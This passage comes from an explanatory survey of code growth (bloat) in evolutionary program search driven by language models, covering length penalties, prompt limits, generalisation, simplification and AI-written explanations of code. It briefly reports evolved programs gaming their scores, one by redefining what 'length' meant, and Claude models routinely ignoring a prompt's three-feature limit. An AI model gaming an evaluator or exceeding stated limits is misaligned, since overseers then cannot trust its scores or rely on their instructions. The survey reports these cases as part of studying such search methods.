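Repeated editing doesn't always make programs longer. Without selection, the chains of edits that Gurkan and colleagues studied often returned to earlier programs. This suggests growth depends partly on selection and on what the prompt asks for.

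### How much programs grow

Programs edited by language models grow much less than Langdon's did. In the 59 mathematical runs in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numbers. In the 62 runs on programming contests, which started from large programs, the length hardly changed. But each run lasted only 100 rounds, while Langdon's lasted thousands of generations.

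van Stein and colleagues tracked token counts in LLaMEA, a system that in its basic form keeps one program and tries to improve it. The counts rose over the search, especially with GPT-4o. EoH's programs for route planning also became more complex as the search went on.

Some growth is useful. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) evolved code that estimates the effect of a treatment, such as how much a job training programme raises earnings. The baseline programs had a median length of 54 lines, and the evolved programs had a median of 104. The median was 119.5 lines when the true effects were hidden and the search had to use an estimated score.

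Language models also described each program in words. The median description grew from 172.5 words for the baselines to 263 for the evolved programs and 279.5 for those evolved with the estimated score. The evolved programs therefore seem to use more elaborate methods, as well as more code. They were often more accurate too, and growth that improves a program isn't bloat. On held-out data about premature infants, the evolved programs' average error was 1.39, compared with 2.41 for the best standard method.

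In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved Python functions that land a simulated spacecraft. They write that going from 45 to 200 model calls shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, while the share of successful landings rose from 40% to 70%. However, their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for the programs from 45 calls, which would mean that the code grew. Because of this discrepancy, the study is poor evidence that longer searches simplify programs.

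### Penalties for length

Parsimony pressure is any part of a search that favours shorter or simpler programs. The most direct kind subtracts a penalty from the score:

- Adjusted fitness = fitness − c × length

Suppose spam filter A has 10 lines and is right 92% of the time, and spam filter B has 40 lines and is right 95% of the time:

| Penalty per line (c) | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 95 | B |
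| 0.05 | 91.5 | 93 | B |
| 0.2 | 90 | 87 | A |

The winner changes at c = 0.1, where the penalty for B's 30 extra lines equals the three points of accuracy they add. The choice of c depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for a shorter program, which can't be determined from the data.

A heavy length penalty can make the search prefer a trivial program. On the text messages described earlier, a two-line function that always returns `False` is right 86.6% of the time. With a penalty of one point per line, it scores 84.6, while A scores only 82. A fixed penalty can also be too light early in the search, when a single edit may add five points, and too heavy later, when a good edit adds a tenth of a point.

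With DisCo's BIC score, nobody has to choose a weight, but the rest of the code is free because only adjustable numbers count.

In 2008, Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee proposed recalculating the weight in every generation:

- c = Cov(length, fitness) / Var(length)

The penalty per line is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when fitness is plotted against length. Suppose a population has three programs, with 10, 20 and 30 lines and fitness scores of 80, 86 and 88. The slope is 0.4 points per line, and subtracting this penalty gives adjusted scores of 76, 78 and 76. The 20-line program now scores highest because its fitness is higher than expected for its length.

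With this weight, adjusted fitness is uncorrelated with program length. If each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its adjusted fitness, selection does not change the expected average length.

The guarantee covers only selection, so the average length stays constant only if the edits don't change it either. If a language model adds three lines to every program it edits, the average program will still grow by about three lines per generation. The basic version also keeps the average length at its current level, even if the programs are already too long. When shorter programs score better, the slope is negative and the penalty becomes a reward for length. With only 20 programs, the estimated slope can be far off.

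### Preferring the shorter of two equals

Another option is to compare lengths only when two programs have the same fitness. FunSearch uses a softer version of this rule. After it has chosen a cluster of programs with identical scores, it picks a program of length ℓ, measured in characters, with this probability:

- Probability ∝ exp(−(ℓ − shortest) / longest)

In a cluster of two programs of 200 and 400 characters, the shorter one is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. This ratio never exceeds about 2.7, however long the other program is.

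This approach never gives up accuracy for brevity, but it only weakly limits program length. A program that is ten times as long as another and very slightly better goes into a higher-scoring cluster, so the two are never compared on length. Among programs with equal scores, the search can select a shorter version only if it has already generated one. At the end of the search, c12 still had five useless branches, although deleting them would not have changed its score.

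*LLM-Meta-SR* also describes an older method called double tournament selection, which first runs contests on fitness and then favours the smaller winners. The method can therefore select a short program over a longer one with slightly better fitness.

### Limits in the prompt

The simplest way to keep a language model's code short is to ask for short code. *LLM-Meta-SR* asked for at most 30 lines, not counting blank lines and comments, but its best programs had a median length of 48 lines with GPT-4.1 mini and 47 with GPT-5 mini.

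The evaluator could enforce the limit by rejecting longer programs, as classical genetic programming often does, but each rejection wastes a call to the model. A strict line limit might also lead the model to put more into each line, making the code harder to read.

EoH's prompt for removing unneeded parts targets dead code directly, although the model has to identify it correctly.

### Selecting on score and length together

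Models don't always stay within the limit, so *LLM-Meta-SR* also considers length when deciding which programs survive. The system evolves Python functions that choose which formulas become parents in another evolutionary search, which fits formulas to data. Each function's fitness is the average R² of the resulting formulas on four tables.

In each generation, the system combines 20 old programs with up to 20 new ones and keeps 20. One program dominates another if it scores at least as well and is no longer. Each program then gets this survival score:

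- Survival score = −(sum of its similarity to each program that dominates it)

Similarity compares the wording, structure and data flow of the two pieces of code. Here is an example:

| Program | Fitness | Lines | Dominated by | Survival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 45 | none | 0 |
| B, nearly a copy of A | 0.85 | 80 | A (similarity 0.9) | −0.9 |
| C | 0.60 | 15 | none | 0 |

If only two programs can survive, the system keeps A and C. B is redundant, so losing it does little harm. But C survives only because it is short, and a population could fill up with short programs that perform badly. At the end of the search, the system ignores length and returns the program with the highest fitness.

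To measure the effect, the researchers removed both the prompt limit and the selection on length. They did this in versions with and without expert advice in the prompt. The table shows medians of three runs, except that the 0.75 and 222 lines come from the only run that finished within 24 hours:

| Model and prompt | Fitness, with control | Fitness, without | Lines, with control | Lines, without |
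|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, advice | 0.84 | 0.84 | 43 | 80 |
| GPT-5 mini, advice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50 | 124 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no advice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 41 | 222 |
| GPT-5 mini, no advice | 0.81 | 0.80 | 36 | 211 |

Length control shortened the code by between about half and more than four fifths with no loss of fitness, so almost all the extra lines were bloat. It also saved tokens, since longer programs make prompts and answers longer. The experiment removed the prompt limit and the selection rule together, so it doesn't show which one shortened the code more.

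The best evolved function itself applies parsimony pressure to the formulas, favoring shorter ones, as the expert advice had suggested. It chooses one parent by error and uses size to break ties. For the other parent, it adds a size penalty whose weight doubles during the search, so that early generations can explore larger formulas. Compared with a method designed to control bloat, it gave significantly better results on 69 of 116 other tables and worse results on 10, though its formulas were slightly larger.

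### Uncertainty estimators that broke the limit

Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, had much less success with a limit in the prompt, but the programs that broke it worked well. The task was to detect false statements. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, processes a short factual claim. An evolved program then turns Llama's internal numbers, such as the probability of each token, into one uncertainty score, which should be higher for false claims. (These aren't fully transparent programs, because a neural network supplies their inputs.)

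Most searches started from Sequence Probability, an existing method based on the probability of the whole claim, and tried two new programs in each of 500 rounds. A program's fitness was its AUC on training examples from one dataset, PopQA. Seleznyov and colleagues then tested the programs on held-out PopQA claims and on eight other datasets.

The prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features." OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B stayed within this limit. Some of its programs gave more weight to later tokens, and another measured whether the probabilities fell towards the end of the claim. The Claude models routinely exceeded the limit, using 10 to 30 features. The best Claude program was a weighted sum of 36 features, none of which dominated.

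Both groups of programs beat the existing methods on average over the nine datasets, and Claude's programs generalised better. AUC improved by up to 6.7% relative to the baseline. The best evolved programs were significantly better than Sequence Probability on six datasets and tied with it on one. The top score is slightly inflated because the researchers ranked the 30 shortlisted Claude programs by their test results.

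They also checked whether longer programs from the same model had a higher AUC on held-out PopQA claims:

| Model | Relation between line count and AUC |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | consistently positive |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | consistently positive |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none; programs cluster around 70 and 50 at any length |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reliable; slight upward drift in one run |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reliable; slight upward drift in one run |
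| gpt-oss-120B | not reliable; programs widely scattered |

Only two of the six models reliably got better results from extra code. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, so the ability doesn't simply improve with each release. Seleznyov and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.6 proposed less varied programs, but they didn't test this.

The exact weights in the long programs seem to matter little, and the choice of features probably matters more. Seleznyov and colleagues took the features from two programs written by Claude and fitted new weights with logistic regression. The new weights were almost unrelated to the old ones. On the eight datasets other than PopQA, they lowered the best program's average AUC by about 0.01 and raised a mid-ranked program's by about as much.

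Giving the search more information did not help either. With gpt-oss-120B, programs that used Llama's output probabilities in detail had an AUC of 78.3 on PopQA, compared with 75.1 for programs that used its attention maps instead and 74.1 for those that used its hidden states. Sequence Probability also had an AUC of 74.1. Adding expert knowledge to the prompt lowered the best score from 78.7 to 76.8.

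Neither group of programs transferred well to a different task, that of deciding which of Llama's longer answers to withhold. On a scale where random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering 100, the Sequence Probability baseline scored 54.4. Five of the Claude programs scored between 53.7 and 54.5, and eight from gpt-oss-120B scored between 50.4 and 54.4. The long programs lost their advantage over the baseline but held up better than most of the short ones.

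### Do shorter programs generalise better?

The usual argument for short programs is that there are fewer of them. A search through longer programs has far more candidates, and so more chances to find one that fits the data by luck. This is why length appears in the bound for short programs described earlier.

A language model proposes only a few of the possible programs. Suppose it writes N classifiers without seeing the m examples that the evaluator uses. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every classifier is within this distance of its true accuracy:

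- √(ln(2N / δ) / (2m))

For 1,000 classifiers, 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the distance is about 5 percentage points. Program length doesn't appear in the formula, so the distance is the same for a 200-line program as for a 10-line one. Evolution weakens this guarantee because later prompts contain scores from the same examples, but the guarantee still helps explain how a program with 36 features can work on new data. Seleznyov and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's prior knowledge and the selection process together limit overfitting.

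These results show that long programs can generalise well, but not that length helps. The Claude models may simply come up with more useful features than gpt-oss-120B does, and their programs might have done just as well with only their best three features, but no experiment held these models to the limit.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, where a language model wrote programs to predict the next move of a person or a software agent, for example in a small grid world. Higher accuracy went with shorter programs. But the prompt asked for concise code, and the method also favoured short programs indirectly, because it starts by weighting each program by the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token program starts with about 38,000 times the weight of a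 200-token one. The comparison also covers different numbers of candidate programs, and having more candidates could improve accuracy. The method did not use evolutionary search, so the result shows little about bloat.

Van Stein and colleagues found that more complex code tended to score better on bin packing and general optimisation problems, but worse on route planning. These correlations are hard to interpret because programs usually become both longer and better as a search goes on, even if the added length does nothing to improve the score.

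Keeping programs the same size doesn't prevent overfitting. In the contest runs reported in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, the code hardly grew, yet two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were tested on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

When later rounds of a search mostly adjust numbers, stopping early and tuning a shorter program may avoid some of the growth. In the mathematical runs, the researchers took 15 programs from partway through a search and let an ordinary optimiser adjust their numbers, with only 24 evaluations each. Thirteen matched or beat the best program from the complete search.

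## Understanding and simplifying a program after the search

A long search produces far more code than anyone can read. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of AlphaEvolve's interface, a run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long.

The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. They judged progress mostly without reading code. The chart of the best score over time gave the quickest clues, because a tiny rise might be rounding error while a large jump might mean a new strategy. They also looked at the objects the programs had built, such as sets of points, and at pictures of them. Short summaries by a language model were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. They couldn't rely on the score alone, because programs often scored well without solving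 the problem. One program, for example, defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant.

Someone eventually has to read a classifier's code, because the classifier builds no object that people can check instead, but they don't have to read every program in the search. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair each member of one set with exactly one member of another. One run produced 73 programs that computed only 26 different mappings, so reading one program per mapping would cut the work by almost two thirds. It also helps to start from the simplest program that scores nearly as well as the best, as Wang and colleagues did.

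### Repairing a ten-line program

Here is an invented spam filter with some typical leftovers from a search:

```python
def is_spam(message):
    t = message.lower()
    words = t.split()
    s = 1.93 * t.count("!")
    if "free" in t and "http" in t:
        s += 8.17
    if "FREE" in t:
        s += 5.02
    s += 0.31 * t.count("$")
    return s > 7.46
```

Simplification can start with code that can't affect the result. Nothing uses `words`, and the test for "FREE" always fails because the second line has already converted the message to lower case. Removing these three lines doesn't change the output for any message. The failed test may be a bug, though. If capital letters are a sign of spam, fixing the test would help more than deleting it.

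The next step is to delete the remaining parts one at a time and rescore the program after each deletion. Suppose its accuracy is 95%, and falls to 91% without the exclamation marks and 88% without the free-link test, but stays at 95% without the dollar-sign line, so that line can be removed. This step preserves behaviour only approximately, because the deleted line can change the answer for messages with six or more dollar signs, and the test messages may not include any. Rescoring after every deletion is important because two tests may catch the same messages, in which case removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the messages through.

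The third step is to replace the fitted constants with small whole numbers. Three exclamation marks score 5.79 and four score 7.72, so it takes more than three to pass the limit of 7.46. A free link scores 8.17, which is enough by itself. The numbers 1.93, 8.17 and 7.46 can therefore become 1, 4 and 3 without changing any decision. The replacement is exact only because exclamation marks come in whole numbers. If the input were a house price, rounding a threshold would change the answer for every price between the old value and the new one.

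If a deletion costs some accuracy, refitting the remaining constants may win part of it back.

The fourth step is to rewrite the code for clarity, which should preserve behaviour exactly:

```python
def is_spam(message):
    text = message.lower()
    free_and_link = "free" in text and "http" in text
    return free_and_link or text.count("!") > 3
```

This makes the same decisions as the five-line spam filter described earlier.

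The last step is to run the original and the new version on the same inputs and compare their answers one by one, because two programs can get the same total score while making mistakes on different messages. If the versions agree on 3,000 randomly chosen messages, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of messages of that kind. Unusual messages need separate tests. For example, the original gives a message of 30 dollar signs 9.3 points and marks it as spam, while the new version lets it through because it lacks the deleted line.

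*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) automates the first two steps for programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. These programs are not fully transparent, because a neural network labels the images. The simplifier removes every value that doesn't feed into the return statement, and repeats this because each removal can leave other values unused. A linear regression assigns a weight to each feature the program returns, and the simplifier drops any feature whose weight is less than 5% of the largest. Unlike removing unused values, dropping features can change the program's estimates. The 5% rule also assumes that the features have similar scales, since a feature with values in the thousands can matter a lot even if its weight is small. DiSciPLE simplifies every program during the search, but the method would work equally well on a finished one.

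A language model can help simplify a program when simple deletions stop working. *SimP* (2026) describes a tool that shrinks a program that triggers a bug while keeping the bug. The tool first deletes code by syntax rules, because these are fast. When progress slows, it uses a language model, then runs the rules again to clean up the model's output. The same order should suit an evolved classifier, with a check that the score hasn't dropped instead of a check for the bug.

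Simplification doesn't make every program understandable, as the four-line packing rule c14 shows.

### Explanations that don't match the code

Language models can also explain a program in words. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used ChatGPT 4.0 to explain factory job-scheduling formulas produced by an older type of evolutionary search. In one explanation, ChatGPT described a formula as using transport times and slack (the spare time before a job is due). The formula does use transport times, but it contains neither slack nor due dates.

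Another formula includes this expression:

- min(NPT, W) × (NIQ − NIQ) + (NIQ + NIQ) / W

NPT is the typical processing time of the job's next operation, W is the job's importance, and NIQ is the number of operations waiting in a queue. The first product is always zero, so the expression simplifies to 2 × NIQ / W. ChatGPT describes the formula as balancing waiting time, importance and remaining work, but doesn't point out that the first product is useless.

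Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like these. A reader can catch the first kind by searching the code for every quantity named in the explanation. Simplifying the program before asking for an explanation leaves less code for the model to misread.

A program's comments can be wrong too, as some of LeaPR's feature descriptions were. Brown and colleagues tried to detect such mismatches automatically. Each of their programs began with a description of what it did, and a language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the code implemented that description. They wanted to tell bad ideas from good ideas with faulty code. But when the same model scored the same program several times, the scores covered the whole range. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend using language models to filter out bad programs, such as those that cheat, rather than to score programs.

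The descriptions varied in quality. The one for a successful bijection was more than 600 words long and sketched why the mapping was reversible, which could help a mathematician prove the result after careful checking. In a related task, some long descriptions contained elaborate definitions that the researchers found to be meaningless when they tried to construct an example. Working through a small example by hand is therefore a good first test of any description.

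Another approach is to write the explanation before the code. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) searches over design ideas expressed in words and generates code only to test them. The paper reports that this often works better than searching over code, but notes that an idea can leave out important implementation details. A good score is also evidence for the idea only if the code follows it.

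### Rebuilding a program from its description

In 2023, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure interpretability without human readers. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in plain language, without going through it line by line.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the explanation for programming jargon and requests a new one if it finds any.
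3. A third copy sees the explanation but not the program, and writes five programs from it.
4. Ordinary code compares the behaviour of each new program with the original and keeps the best match.

The score is the average similarity between the originals and their best matches, where 1 means identical behaviour. Ten ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting scored 1, while ten programs for the same tasks from a contest for unreadable code scored 0.

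The researchers also tested programs that play a strategy game, before and after adding lines that had no effect on play. Here similarity is the share of game situations in which both programs choose the same action:

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 produced by a search | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In the "more useless lines" column, the searched programs have 23 extra lines and the human ones have 71. A different program picked at random from the same search also matched the original in 73% of situations, so with 23 useless lines the explanation was no more informative than a random pick, even though the program played exactly as before. This is a good reason to remove dead code before trying to understand a program.

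A successful reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information for a model with GPT-4's knowledge to rebuild the program, but a person may know much less. Bashir and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may understand strategy games better than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. For familiar tasks, a few words such as "prints the first 100 prime numbers" are enough to write a working program, even if they don't explain how the original code works. The test also doesn't measure how long a person would need to understand the program. Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with people the gold standard.

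Asking a model to predict a program's output is more direct, but prior knowledge causes problems there too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of neural text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70%. Explanations helped three of the four models slightly and did not help the fourth. When the researchers replaced the class names with codes, the best explanation only revealed which code stood for which class.

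A model could likewise guess that a spam filter will flag an offer of a free prize, without reading the filter's code. "Happy birthday!!!!" is a more informative test, because the simplified filter wrongly flags it for having four exclamation marks.

### Understanding the search with EvoMaestro

Understanding a search, unlike understanding the final program, means knowing which ideas it has tried, which ones failed and whether it is still making progress. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface designed mainly to help users understand the search. It shows the programs as a tree coloured by score, summarises their strategies and includes a chatbot that explains code. Users can also suggest a change, merge two programs or stop the search from building on a program.

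One of the researchers used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over a week to improve a program that routes network traffic. He noticed from the running times alone that the leading programs finished within 20 seconds although the limit was 50, and told the system to keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people (ten graduate students and two software engineers). Each person used both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's web interface, with a different task for each. One task was to plan a drone's flight path, and the other was to assign computing jobs to servers. Each search had already produced about 50 programs. Participants had 15 minutes to find promising programs, describe the main strategies and look for programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. They then spent ten minutes proposing changes.

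Afterwards, they rated how well each interface helped them understand different things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect size is the chance that a random rating of EvoMaestro is higher than a random rating of ShinkaEvolve's interface, minus the chance that it is lower:

| What the interface helped with | ShinkaEvolve, median | EvoMaestro, median | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the programs evolved | 5 | 6 | 0.45 |
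| Strategies in different branches | 5 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Finding unusual programs | 5 | 7 | 0.52 |
| Comparing programs | 5 | 6 | 0.49 |
| The algorithm each program uses | 5 | 6 | 0.37 |

EvoMaestro also scored significantly higher on three questions about ease of use, and participants reported a lower mental workload with it. The smallest of the eight effects was on the question about the algorithm each program uses, which is the question closest to understanding a final program.

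These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Liang and colleagues don't report whether participants described the programs correctly. Three of the 12 had also taken part in the interviews that shaped EvoMaestro's design, which may have made them more favourable. The chatbot had the highest average rating for helping people understand code, 6.4 out of 7, but a convincing false explanation could raise the ratings as much as a true one. Liang and colleagues warn that the chatbot's explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that users may miss the errors, especially outside their own field.

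No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people an evolved program and measured how well they could predict its output. Researchers have run prediction tests with people for explanations of other machine-learning models, but these tests are expensive. A useful test for evolved programs would compare readers who see the code with readers who see only the task, and include many inputs on which the program makes mistakes.
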